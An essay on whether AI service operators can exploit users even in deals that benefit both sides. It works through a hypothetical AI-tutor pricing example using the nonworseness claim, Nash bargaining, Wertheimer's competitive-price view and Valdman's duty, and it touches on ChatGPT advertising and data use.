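# Can an AI exploit users even in exchanges that leave them better off?

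## What it means to gain from a deal and still be wronged by it

To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair or otherwise wrongful advantage of them for one's own benefit. Philosophers have studied exploitation mainly through sweatshops, commercial surrogacy, organ sales and price gouging after disasters. The people on the weaker side of these deals often end up better off than they would have been without them, which is part of why they agree. Similarly, a user may get more out of an AI service than it costs her and still suspect that the operator (the company that deploys the system and receives what users pay) took more than it should have.

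To "exploit" something can also mean simply to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence, which nobody condemns. Users who complain that a company exploits them mean something more than this. In *Exploitation* (2018), the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis says the common core is that one party benefits from a social relationship with another by taking advantage of that other. Nearly every transaction involves benefiting from a relationship, so the disagreement is almost entirely about what "taking advantage" has to involve before it is wrong.

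### Harmful and mutually beneficial exploitation

Some exploitation harms its victim. Coercive sex trafficking, for example, leaves a person worse off than she was and worse off than she had a right to be. Mutually beneficial exploitation takes place in a deal that leaves both sides better off than no deal would. The political scientist Alan Wertheimer built his 1996 book on exploitation around such deals. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) cite a definition of his in which one party gains unfairly or excessively from a transaction that benefits the other.

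A deal benefits someone if its net effect on them is positive. The 2012 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), which Wertheimer wrote with the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, gives the example of a collector who pays $100 for a book that completes a set. The collector would rather have had it free, but the $100 doesn't make the purchase harmful. By the same reasoning, a subscription fee or a screen full of advertisements is a drawback for the user, but she still benefits from the deal if the service's value to her outweighs that drawback.

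Philosophers concentrate on mutually beneficial exploitation because the harmful kind is less puzzling. Harmful exploitation usually involves force, fraud or injury, any of which would explain the wrong without a theory of exploitation. Some writers would use the word "exploitation" only for harmful cases, but Wertheimer and Zwolinski point out that this would settle very little, because we would still have to ask whether some deals that benefit both sides are wrong, and why.

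### Dividing the surplus

Suppose a student would pay at most $100 a month for an AI tutor. Serving her costs the operator $10 a month, and it won't accept less. It offers her the tutor for $90 a month, and she subscribes.

A buyer's reservation price is the most they would pay, and a seller's is the least they would accept. Here the student's is $100 and the operator's is $10, so any price in between leaves both better off. The $90 difference is the surplus, the total gain the deal creates. If the price is *p*, the student gains 100 − *p* and the operator gains *p* − 10. These gains add up to 90 at any price in that range, so the price only determines how the two sides split the surplus.

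| Monthly price | Student's gain | Operator's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | $0 | $0 |
| $90 (the operator's quote) | $10 | $80 |
| $55 (equal split) | $45 | $45 |
| $20 | $80 | $10 |

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that when a deal benefits both sides, neither gains at the other's expense. Wertheimer and Zwolinski disagree. Both parties prefer any price in the range to no deal, but each extra dollar for the operator is a dollar less for the student.

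These numbers measure gains in dollars, but $10 may matter more to a student than $80 does to a company. They also take the reservation prices as given, though a reservation price can reflect bad luck or wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who must sell her phone quickly because a thief has emptied her hotel room. She might get $1,000 for it given time, but with only one buyer at hand she will take as little as $100. The student's $100 likewise measures what she would give up in her current situation, however she got there.

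### Better off than what?

At $90, the student is $10 better off than with no tutor and $35 worse off than at the equal-split price of $55. The first comparison uses the no-deal baseline, which is how she would have fared without the exchange. The second uses the fair-deal baseline, which is how she would have fared if the exchange had been on fair terms.

In Wertheimer and Zwolinski's example, a hardware store raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after an unexpected blizzard, and a customer to whom it is now worth more than $30 buys one. She is better off than if she had gone home without a shovel, but worse off than if she had paid the usual price. Even if we call that loss a harm, which would make all exploitation harmful, she still differs from victims who are worse off by both comparisons.

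In a starker version from Vrousalis, two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other, whose work produces a surplus of 96 units. The owner keeps 95 and the worker gets 1, so the worker now has 6, up from 5. If they had shared the surplus equally, each would have had 53.

Vrousalis also notes that measuring the worker's loss from 53 instead of from 5 requires a principled reason for choosing that baseline, such as fairness, rights or freedom from domination. The fair-deal baseline therefore depends on a theory of what was wrong with the deal and can't supply one. The $55 in the tutor example is a placeholder for the fair price that such a theory would have to set. If the fair price were $40, the student's shortfall would be $50, and if it were $90, she would have no shortfall.

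### Unfair terms and unfair process

A complaint about the $90 may be that the terms are unfair, which is substantive unfairness, or that the two sides reached them unfairly, which is procedural unfairness. If the operator quotes $90 openly, and the student understands the offer and thinks it over, any unfairness must be substantive. If the operator falsely tells her that every student pays the same, the deal is procedurally unfair, and it would be just as procedurally unfair if the false statement had led her to pay $55.

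Daniel Susser's *Exploitation in the Platform Age* applies the distinction to digital platforms. A sweatshop owner can be entirely frank about wages and conditions, and workers with few alternatives can weigh the job and take it, yet the terms may still seem unfair. Ride-hail drivers have a different grievance, which is that platforms set their pay with opaque algorithms that keep changing. Susser counts this as procedural unfairness even if the resulting pay is fair.

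A lopsided result or a desperate customer is not enough by itself to make a deal exploitative. A hospital gets free labour from its volunteers, but it would be odd to accuse it of exploiting them for that reason alone. A patient who will die without an operation has no real choice about having one, but a surgeon who charges a reasonable fee does not exploit her. Both examples come from Wertheimer and Zwolinski.

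### Money, attention and data

The student pays her tutor money, while users of AI systems also give up their attention and personal data, often in the same transaction.

The familiar case involves money, and AI now helps set the amount. According to AsiaOne's *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026), AI tools help American businesses decide what to charge by predicting how customers might respond, while digital price tags replace paper ones in grocery aisles. A seller can go further and use data about one buyer to set that buyer's price. The industry calls this personalised pricing, and critics call it surveillance pricing.

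ChatGPT is the obvious everyday example of users exchanging attention for a service. OpenAI began testing advertisements there in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. It explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the advertisements help fund the infrastructure behind those plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* records that they were available in 89 countries by 21 October, when more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. Someone on the Free plan can turn the advertisements off without paying, but then gets fewer messages and loses some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI therefore comes close to stating how much extra service users get in exchange for their attention.

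Users of the same product also give OpenAI data in exchange for the service. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, if a user leaves personalisation on, the company may use her past chats and saved memories to select advertisements. OpenAI states that advertisers never see the chats and receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. If she switches personalisation off, she still sees advertisements matched to her current conversation, so she gives up less data but just as much attention. A Go subscriber who leaves personalisation on gives OpenAI money, attention and data.

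A surplus need not be money, so the idea applies to these cases too. In Susser's example, when someone helps a friend move house, the friend gets free labour, and both enjoy the company and grow closer. Such a surplus is harder to measure. A student whose tutor was funded by advertising would have a kind of reservation price, the amount of advertising she would tolerate before leaving, but she has probably never worked it out and nobody quotes her a figure.

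### How wrong, and what to do about it

Wertheimer separates two questions that arguments about exploitation tend to conflate. The moral weight of an exploitative deal is how wrong it is. Its moral force concerns what the parties or society have reason to do because of that wrong, and in particular whether the state should prohibit such deals or refuse to enforce them.

How seriously a deal wrongs someone doesn't settle whether to regulate it. Someone might think the $90 quote is a serious wrong and still oppose a cap on tutor prices, for fear that the operator would withdraw and the student would lose her $10 gain. Someone else might think it wrongs each student only slightly but favour a rule because the operator quotes such prices to millions of people and the rule would be cheap to enforce. Leaving a practice unregulated also doesn't make it trivial. Wertheimer and Zwolinski suggest that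 the disposition not to take unfair advantage of others may be among the more important virtues, even where there are good reasons not to punish people who lack it.

Intervention can also stop short of a ban. TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, believes it currently lacks the authority to ban personalised pricing but will pursue companies that don't meet its disclosure requirements.

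### The positions

The main views of mutually beneficial exploitation, in a sentence each:

- Defenders of the nonworseness claim hold that a consensual deal which benefits both sides and harms no one else cannot be morally worse than a permissible refusal to deal.
- For Wertheimer the wrong is an unfair division of the gains, which he judges against the price a competitive market would produce if neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure.
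- Hillel Steiner finds exploitation where, because of an earlier injustice, one party gains more from a deal and the other less than they otherwise would have.
- John Roemer traces the wrong to an unjust distribution of property in society at large.
- Robert Goodin and Allen Wood object to using another person's vulnerability for one's own advantage, whatever made that person vulnerable.
- Ruth Sample sees a failure of respect, as when someone profits from a person in need without making sure that the deal meets her basic needs.
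- Vrousalis thinks exploiters profit from domination, meaning power over another person that gets her to serve their ends because they have it, and that they can do so even at a fair price.
- Malmqvist and Szigeti propose that exploitation is an objectionable form of social subordination.
- Benjamin Ferguson adds a condition about the exploiter's mind: besides gaining unfairly, the exploiter must believe, or be negligent in failing to believe, that the gain wrongs the other party.

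Applied to AI, these views differ first over who the exploiter is. Ferguson's condition requires someone with beliefs, but software may be what sets the price. The views also differ over whether the division of the gains matters. It is central for Wertheimer but irrelevant for Vrousalis if the operator has no power over the student. Another difference is the baseline for judging the student's $90 deal, which is no deal under the nonworseness claim and a better deal under a fairness view. Attention and data might be prices like any other, or taking them might wrong users even when the company gives good value in return. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether anyone should intervene.

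## The case that a deal which benefits both sides is no serious wrong

If the student complains that $90 a month is unfair, the operator can answer that it never had to offer her a tutor, that she is $10 a month better off with one, that she knowingly agreed to the price, and that the sale harmed nobody else. If leaving her without a tutor would have been fine, it is hard to see how selling her one on terms she prefers to having none could be a serious wrong.

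The principle behind this answer is the nonworseness claim. Wertheimer named it and stated it on behalf of an imagined defendant, although Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, points out that Wertheimer himself rejected it. In its fullest form it has four conditions:

- The accused party has a right not to deal.
- The deal leaves both parties better off than no deal would.
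- Both parties consent.
- The deal harms nobody else.

If all four conditions hold, the deal supposedly cannot be morally worse than refusing to deal. Some writers use fewer conditions. Berkey's *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* lists one version that requires consent and others that also rule out harm to third parties. The version with all four is the hardest to refute because it excludes deals whose wrongness could be explained by force or harm to bystanders.

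Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, imagines two American electronics firms. One makes its products in Chinese sweatshops, and people condemn it for the wages it pays. The other uses automated factories in California, and people praise it for keeping production at home, though it does nothing for Chinese workers who would gladly take the jobs. A company that sells an expensive AI tutor could compare itself in the same way to companies that never built one.

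### The paradox, applied to the tutor

Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. The operator may refuse to sell the student a tutor.
2. A sale at $90 is better for her than a refusal, and she consents to it. The operator gains too, and nobody else loses.
3. A sale like that is not morally worse than a refusal.
4. If one option is permissible, so is any other option that is not morally worse.
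5. So the operator may sell her the tutor at $90.
6. Yet selling it at $90 seems wrong, if a fair price would be much lower.

The argument works just as well at $99, where the student gains a dollar. If it succeeds, any agreement that improves both parties' welfare is permissible, however unfairly it divides the gains. Ferguson (2024) states this principle in *Exploitation's grounding problem* but doesn't rest his own case on it.

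Anyone who thinks the $90 price is wrong has to give up one of the first four premises, and each is hard to give up. Horton (2019) describes the difficulty in *The Exploitation Problem*. If exploiting people is wrong even when they consent to avoid suffering, it seems to follow that we should leave them to suffer instead. Avoiding that conclusion seems to require a very demanding view of what we owe vulnerable people.

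The other way out is to give up the intuition, though it seems to be widely shared. Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* reports a study in which people across the political spectrum had much the same understanding of exploitation, as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. But that finding concerns power as well as price. The $90 sale is certainly unequal, while the operator's power over the student depends on how well she could manage without the purchase.

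### Zwolinski's defence of price gouging

Price gouging means charging far more than usual for essential goods in an emergency. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) argues against three common beliefs about the practice: that laws against it are justified, that it is wrong even if it should be legal, and that it reflects badly on the seller's character.

Zwolinski uses the nonworseness claim against the belief that price gouging is wrong. Most people do nothing for a town after a hurricane. Someone who drives in and sells generators at three times the normal price helps the residents who buy one, since they would rather have the generator than the money. Zwolinski finds it puzzling that providing some help could be worse than providing none. He also thinks the seller is already doing more than morality requires, so it is unfair to impose an extra duty on them.

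Another argument is that high prices discourage people with little need from buying up the stock, though they may also shut out poor people in great need. John Locke made a related case in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in one with normal supplies, because speculators would buy low-priced corn and resell it, and merchants who could never profit from good markets would not survive their losses in bad ones. In a reply to the philosopher Jeremy Snyder, Zwolinski (2009) argues that we should compare market prices with the institutions that could actually replace them, and that Snyder's proposals are less just by that comparison. He accepts that none of this shows that price gougers are virtuous.

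The argument from scarcity doesn't apply well to the tutor. Unless computing capacity is short, one student's subscription doesn't take a tutor away from anyone else, so charging her $90 doesn't direct tutoring to anyone who needs it more. The comparison with companies that offer her nothing still applies.

### Consent to an unfair price

Ferguson starts by granting that an unfair deal is wrong unless something overrides the unfairness. Suppose the student has a claim to be tutored for $55. Can she waive that claim by agreeing to pay $90?

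On the will theory of rights, the student can waive her right against an unfair price, because holding a right means having the authority to demand or waive its enforcement. The interest theory holds that rights protect the holder's interests, and it allows for rights that nobody can waive, such as the right to a legal minimum wage. But Ferguson thinks it can't justify an unwaivable right here. A fair price serves the student's interests best, an unfair one less well, and no tutor worst of all. If her interests are too weak to give her a right against being refused, it is odd that they should give her an unwaivable right against an unfair price, which she prefers to refusal.

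Ferguson then looks at what else we let people consent to. Adults buy cigarettes and lottery tickets that tend to leave them worse off, and we usually think that their valid consent waives their complaint. People also give their labour away. Ferguson had an old smartwatch that would have fetched about $75 on eBay. He thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. He suggests that if he could sell it at a fair price or give it away, he could also agree to a price in between.

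He concludes that unfairness wrongs someone only when that person's consent is invalid, for instance because of deception or a threat to do something impermissible. A $90 price that the operator quotes openly may be unfair, but it doesn't wrong a student who understands and accepts it. If the operator lied to get her agreement, the lie would be the primary wrong, and the unfair price would also wrong her. This goes further than Zwolinski's *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, which argued mainly that workers' choices give them a claim against interference by outsiders.

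The watch is a shaky comparison, because selling it to the neighbour for $20 would have been a favour and the seller would not have wanted more, whereas the student isn't trying to do the company a favour and would happily pay less. Ferguson anticipates this objection. He replies that the difference lies in the mind of whoever gets the smaller share, which the other party often can't know, so if it mattered, whether a deal wrongs someone would depend on luck. That reply seems weak for consumer subscriptions, because no company could reasonably believe that a student paying $90 means $35 of it as a gift, least of all a company that has used her data to estimate what she will pay.

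He has a better point when he asks why people may forgo gains for someone else's sake but not for their own. The student agrees to pay $90 because she wants the tutor. But she can still accept the deal even if we hold that the operator wrongs her, so her freedom to choose does not by itself settle what the operator may charge.

Faraci objects to the idea of a waiver. If I owe you $100 and offer only $50, you may take it because you have no way of getting the rest, but I still owe you $50. This is persuasive about debts, but a debtor has no right to pay nothing. Ferguson can therefore say that your consent was never valid, because I got it by an impermissible threat to withhold the money. The operator, by assumption, has a right to refuse the student, so the debt example counts against Ferguson only if the operator owes the student something whether or not they deal.

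Another problem, according to Kates, is that one person's waiver can hurt others. A worker who accepts a very low wage weakens the bargaining position of workers who would hold out for more. He treats this as an empirical question and thinks the effect may be slight when jobs are plentiful. Something similar could happen with subscriptions if the operator's pricing system used each $90 sale as evidence that students like her will pay that much. She can consent to that price only for herself.

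That would break the condition about harm to others. According to Kates, Erik Malmqvist makes this a general reply to the nonworseness claim, arguing that voluntary deals which benefit both sides often have bad effects on third parties. Where they do, the sceptic's argument fails. But then other students are the ones with a complaint, as Ferguson observes of such effects generally, and this doesn't explain how the operator wronged the student who got a tutor for $90.

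### Duties that bind only those who deal

Plausibly, the operator needn't deal with the student, but must deal fairly if it does. Some duties clearly have this form. In Wertheimer's example, a man has no duty to marry a particular woman, but he must treat her fairly if he does. Kates notes that defenders of the nonworseness claim can accept this and deny that commercial relationships are anything like marriage.

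They also object that such duties penalise people for helping, and Faraci agrees that some would. An example is a rule that you must give 10 percent of your income to charity if you give anything at all. The rule is bizarre because the value of helping people, which is the reason to give, would count against a small gift but not against giving nothing.

He thinks fairness works differently. If the operator refuses the student, there is no surplus to divide. If it sells her the tutor at the quoted price, it takes $80 of the $90 surplus. The duty to deal fairly limits how much the operator may keep, but doesn't require it to be more generous because it has already been generous. This seems to me to describe the student's complaint correctly, since the operator was never simply helping her.

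Faraci also finds an ambiguity in "morally worse", which can mean that an outcome is less good or that an act is more wrong. The outcome may be better if the student gets a tutor and gains $10 than if the student gets nothing, while taking an unfair share is still more wrong than refusing. Many people already accept this distinction in other cases. For example, they think a surgeon who kills one patient to save five acts wrongly, even though more people survive.

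Even someone who judges acts purely by their outcomes can agree, if fairness counts as part of the outcome. The operator could help the student without sacrificing fairness by selling at a fair price, so Faraci gives fairness priority when judging the operator. An outsider who can only allow or prevent the $90 sale has to choose between fairness and the student's welfare, and in that case Faraci gives welfare priority. He admits that this weighting is ad hoc. He argues that nobody can defend the nonworseness claim without taking sides on what matters morally, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is false.

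One uncomfortable result is that turning the student away might be morally better than charging her $90, though she would disagree. In earlier work, which Faraci discusses, Ferguson accepted a weaker nonworseness claim, that where mutually beneficial deals are possible, at least one is better than no deal. A sale at $55 could then be better than refusing to sell, and a sale at $90 worse. Faraci doubts that this adequately accounts for the thought that an unfair benefit is worth more than fair poverty.

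Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, avoids the result by denying that a wrong act must be worse than a permissible one. Suppose a building is about to collapse on two children, and a passer-by can save either one or both of them by sacrificing both arms. Saving neither is permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one is wrong, since saving the other would require no further sacrifice, yet it is surely no worse than saving neither. Muñoz calls the passer-by's permission to avoid the sacrifice a prerogative. It doesn't make avoiding the sacrifice any better, and it doesn't permit the passer-by to make the sacrifice and save only one child. Similarly, a person's right to refuse a deal need not include a right to make an exploitative one.

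This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the $90 price is wrong. Charging $55 instead would cost the operator $35 a month, and if costs can justify refusing the student, they might also justify the higher price. Muñoz acknowledges this problem and says that solving it requires a deeper account of what is wrong with exploitation.

Kates argues that a person's claim to a share depends on who made the thing being divided. If you bake a cake alone and give me a small slice, I can't complain. If you supply the oven and ingredients and I do the baking, part of the cake is mine, whatever I agreed to accept. He thinks sweatshop workers are in the baker's position. He doubts that consumers are, because they don't usually help produce what they buy, so he also doubts that price gouging is exploitation. His argument therefore gives little support to a student who only pays for the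 tutor. She would have a stronger case if her corrections and past sessions had improved it.

### Is the operator free to refuse?

The remaining option, which Horton takes, is to deny that refusal was innocent. As Muñoz sets out Horton's view, it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when you could do so without making yourself or anyone else worse off and without violating any moral constraint. Suppose Bob needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight, and you will pay only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day. His labour is worth far more than $1,000 to you, so you could give him much easier work and still break even. It is therefore wrong either to refuse him or to employ him in the sweatshop.

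For the tutor, the break-even price is $10. But going without a tutor may not be a significant harm, and $10 covers only the cost of serving one student, so an operator that charged everyone $10 would never recover what it spent on building the tutor. Muñoz objects more generally that a break-even deal isn't always available, and that profiting from Bob would still look like exploitation if the only choices were the sweatshop, a gift of $1,000, and doing nothing.

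According to Faraci, Adam Bailey argues that anyone committed to producing the most good should reject the nonworseness claim. A strict version of that commitment would also condemn refusing to deal whenever a better deal was possible. Faraci replies that few philosophers who judge acts by their outcomes are so strict.

The operator seems less free to refuse service once the student has come to depend on the tutor. Suppose she began at $20 a month and has used the tutor for two years. It has a record of everything she has struggled with, and her college has closed its tutoring centre because so few students still went. Just before her exams, the operator raises the price to $90. Paying still leaves her better off than losing the tutor now, so the deal still benefits both sides.

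A promise, a contract or serious need could oblige the operator to continue. Ferguson allows that people in danger may have a claim that others deal with them, perhaps even when the danger isn't immediate. The duty to protect the vulnerable that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Goodin would go further, since it can apply even if the operator didn't cause the student's dependence. Even so, Ferguson is surely right that a general duty to make every mutually beneficial deal would be far too demanding. A student who could move to a rival tutor next week has little claim to continued service, much less than a blind user who relies on an AI system to read her letters and has no substitute.

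A middle position is that the operator may stop serving the student but not overnight, perhaps because it owes her a term's notice and a copy of her records. If it tells her to pay $90 or lose the tutor tonight, it threatens something it has no right to do, which on Ferguson's account makes the offer coercive and her consent invalid. The nonworseness claim applies again if it tells her to pay $90 or find another tutor by the summer, because it then threatens nothing impermissible.

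But if the operator has a duty to keep serving a student who depends on the tutor, shutting it down would wrong her more than raising the price to $90. The same reasoning applies in a case Ferguson borrows from Vrousalis, in which someone finds a woman trapped in a pit and could rescue her without losing anything. Charging the woman an extortionate price is wrong, but leaving her there to die is worse.

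## The view that the wrong is an unfair division of the gains

We can't call a rescuer's price extortionate, or the student's $90 unfair, without some idea of what a fair price would be. Many philosophers think the wrong of exploitation is an unfair division of the gains. On their view, the operator wrongs the student by keeping too much of the $90 surplus. Ferguson counts Wertheimer, Steiner, Roemer and Sample among those who trace exploitation to unfair distribution, though they disagree about what makes a distribution unfair.

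If they are right, there should be a way to work out what the student ought to pay. The obvious candidate is $55, which has so far been only a placeholder.

### An equal split

Perhaps a deal is fair when both sides gain equally from it. Fairness can't simply mean swapping two things of equal value, because people trade only when they value things differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that makes this view attractive. An hour of a worker's labour is worth $10 to an employer. The worker has no other options and would accept anything above $2, so the employer pays $3. The deal creates a surplus of $8 an hour, and the employer keeps $7 of it. An equal split would mean a wage of $6, and the $3 shortfall seems to explain what is wrong with the wage.

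By this standard the tutor should cost $55. At $90 the operator keeps 89% of the surplus.

An equal split gives a different price for each buyer. Someone who would pay at most $40 for the same tutor should be charged $25, and someone who would pay at most $300 should be charged $155. An operator that wanted to be fair in this sense would have to find out what each customer was willing to pay and personalise its prices.

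An equal split may also give too little to people who are badly off. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, a paper on how AI systems can benefit or wrong the people they affect, London and Heidari (2023) attribute to Ballantyne the view that a badly off party should receive the largest share. For a poor student, that would put the price below $55, but the view doesn't specify how far below.

### The Nash bargaining solution

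In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out what two rational people would agree on if they bargained over a surplus. A bargaining problem has a status quo point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree, and a set of possible agreements that would leave both better off. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility (how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences), measured from the status quo point.

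Suppose for now that every dollar adds the same utility. The Nash price for the tutor is then the *p* that maximises (100 − *p*)(*p* − 10).

| Monthly price | Student's gain | Operator's gain | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| $40 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| $55 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 |
| $70 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| $90 | 10 | 80 | 800 |

The two gains always add up to 90, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So the Nash price is also $55.

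Nash argued that only his solution satisfies four conditions that any reasonable solution should meet:

- It leaves no gain on the table that one side could have had at no cost to the other.
- It doesn't depend on the units in which we measure either side's utility.
- It treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike.
- It stays the same if we remove options that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen anyway.

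The political philosopher Brian Barry defends the solution differently. He argues that neither side would accept an arbitrator likely to give it less than it could get by bargaining directly, so any arbitrator acceptable to both would have to choose a division close to Nash's solution.

These are reasons to expect rational people to settle on the Nash price, but it is less clear that the price is fair. One problem is that, because of the condition about units, the solution can't take into account that the student may need the money more than the company does. If each dollar matters ten times as much to her as it does to the company, every product in the table becomes ten times as large, and the largest is still the one at $55.

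The result is stranger still if her first few dollars of gain matter most to her. If her utility rises with the square root of her gain, so that gaining $40 is only twice as good for her as gaining $10, the Nash price goes up to $70. Because a small gain gives her much of the benefit of a large one, she has less reason to hold out for more. This is a believable prediction of how the bargaining would end, but as an ideal of fairness it is nearly the opposite of Ballantyne's view.

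A deal can also be fair even if rational bargainers would not reach it. Suppose that the student and the operator agreed on $55 and then each threw away $5 of their $45 gain. That would be irrational, but neither could complain of unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to argue that fairness depends on the proportions in which people share the gains, not on whether they get everything they could.

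### How much the outside option matters

Now suppose the student has an alternative to the tutor, a free rival that is worth $70 a month to her. The operator's tutor is still worth $100 to her, but that is only $30 more than the rival, so she will pay at most $30 for it. The operator still needs $10, so the surplus falls from $90 to $20. The Nash price is the value of *p* that maximises (30 − *p*)(*p* − 10), which is $20.

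| Value to her of the free rival | Most she would pay | Surplus | Nash price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $100 | $90 | $55 |
| $30 | $70 | $60 | $40 |
| $70 | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| $90 | $10 | $0 | $10 |

Every extra dollar of value in the free rival lowers the Nash price by 50 cents. An equal split gives the same prices because it starts from the same reservation prices. At $20, the student is $80 better off than she would be with no tutoring, but she could have had $70 of that from the free rival.

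So anyone who can change the student's alternatives can change what counts as a fair price. If the rival closes, the Nash price goes back up to $55, whether the rival ran out of money or the operator bought it to shut it down. The traveller who has to sell her phone after a burglary has the same problem. If the only buyer at hand would pay up to $200, the Nash price is $150, far less than she might get if she had more time to sell.

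Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, proposes a correction, which is roughly to compare the deal with the one the weaker party would have got if nobody had worsened her alternatives by violating property rights. If the operator had sabotaged the free rival, the benchmark would remain $20, and a price of $55 would be $35 too high. If the rival had simply failed, the benchmark would be $55. This seems right about sabotage, but the explanation of the wrong now depends largely on a theory of rights and less on how the gains are divided.

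### The thirsty hiker

A more basic objection to equal division is that the victim of exploitation can get most of the surplus. A hiker lost in the desert will die without water, and a man sells her his spare bottle for $1,000. This is a clear case of exploitation. But suppose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that she values her life at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to him. The deal then creates a surplus of about $1 million, of which he gets $1,000 and she gets $999,000, or 99.9%. If exploiting someone means taking most of the surplus, the hiker is exploiting the seller.

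Even a much higher price would usually leave the buyer with the larger gain. Friedman, in *What Does Exploit Mean*, considers a seller who demands a house for the water. The buyer loses a house but keeps his life, and most people value their lives considerably more than their houses.

A defender of equal division could reply that a large share doesn't make the hiker an exploiter, because she has no power over the seller and he named the price. That is true, but an equal split would still put the fair price at about $500,000, which implies that he undercharged her by $499,000.

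The defender might also say that the $1 million is unrealistic, because a reservation price is the most someone would actually pay and the hiker can't pay more than she has. But then the verdict depends on her savings. If she has only $1,000, the seller takes the whole surplus. If she has $2,000, his price is exactly fair. If she has $1 million, she takes nearly all of it. The seller treats her the same way in each case, so this reply makes the standard look worse.

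AI users would often be in the hiker's position, though with less at stake. If the tutor cost $20, the student would get $80 of the $90 surplus, and equal division would imply that she owed the operator another $35. By the same reasoning, anyone who benefited greatly from a cheap service would be treating the company unfairly. Understandably, few current theories of exploitation rely on equal division. Nash's solution has the same problem, at least if we measure the hiker's utility in dollars.

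### Wertheimer's competitive price

Wertheimer avoids this result by setting aside how the surplus is divided. For him, the fair price is the one that a hypothetical competitive market would produce without undue pressure or unequal information. Water would be cheap in that market, so the seller overcharges the hiker by almost $1,000, however much she gains.

The idea is old. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas seems to have identified the just price with the prevailing market price, and he thought it unjust to use fraud or a temporary monopoly to charge more. Locke defended high corn prices in a hungry town, but he objected to charging one person more because of his particular distress. In his view, if anchors usually sell for £100, a merchant may not charge the captain of a ship in trouble £5,000 just because the captain has to pay it.

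*Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (Richard 2021) uses one of Wertheimer's examples to show how competition is supposed to protect people. A motorist stuck in a snowstorm would pay up to 100 denarii for a rescue, and a lone rescuer could charge him the full 100. If a second rescuer arrives and the two can't collude, they will undercut each other until the price reaches 50, the least that either will accept. Neither can take unfair advantage of the motorist at that price, because he could turn to the other. According to Richard, this also lets Wertheimer avoid choosing a theory of fairness, because if a seller could afford to offer terms that were fairer by anyone's standard, a competitor would already have offered them.

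Suppose competing companies would sell a tutor like the student's for $20, of which $10 covers the cost of serving her and $10 goes towards building the tutor. Then the $90 quote is $70 too high, and even $55 is $35 too high. Competition works by giving people good alternatives, so Wertheimer in effect judges the price as if the student had the alternatives she would have in a well-functioning market. The fair price therefore stays at $20 even if the operator buys its only rival and closes it.

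A difficulty with this approach is that we have to decide which pressures and which kinds of ignorance to exclude. Students pay universities because professors know things they don't. Someone who forgets her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and nobody wrongs her by selling her one. If a thief took her lunch, a high price seems more objectionable. Similarly, we might feel differently about a student who needs a tutor because she skipped her lectures and one who needs a tutor because her college cancelled them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we may rely on prior ideas of justice to sort these cases. If so, we can't work out what is fair from the hypothetical market alone.

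Wertheimer's standard may also cover too much. In *Exploatering och social underordning*, Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) adapt a case in which someone pays an outrageous price for a used car. The buyer knows he could find an equivalent car for much less if he looked around, but he would rather spend his time on something else. The seller gains far more than the market would allow, but it is hard to believe that he exploits the buyer.

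The standard may also miss some exploitation. Richard observes that defenders of sweatshops can use it to argue that workers on a competitive wage are not exploited, however little they earn. Wertheimer could accept this, because he claims only that the market price is probably not exploitative, and allows that it may still be unjust all things considered.

### Valdman's duty

In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009), Mikhail Valdman argues that the deepest wrong in exploitation is the breach of a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse our offers. The man who overpaid for the car could easily have refused, so the car's seller didn't breach this duty. The hiker can't refuse, and $1,000 is an excessive price for a bottle of water, so the water seller exploits her. She doesn't exploit the seller, because he could have kept his bottle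 and been no worse off.

Both parts of the duty are necessary. Malmqvist and Szigeti describe a remote desert café whose owner makes a decent living by selling water to thirsty hikers at the market price. A customer who will die without water can't refuse, but the owner doesn't exploit him, because the owner's benefit isn't excessive. Malmqvist and Szigeti think Valdman's definition of exploitation is broadly correct.

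Under Valdman's duty, the price the operator may charge for the tutor depends on the student's situation. If she can pass her courses without the tutor, she can reasonably refuse to pay $90, so the operator doesn't exploit her even though it keeps $80 of the surplus. If she has the free rival, the operator could charge her $30 and take the whole surplus without exploiting her. But if she has come to depend on the tutor and her exams are next week, she may not be able to reasonably refuse. Whether the operator exploits her then depends on whether an $80 gain is excessive.

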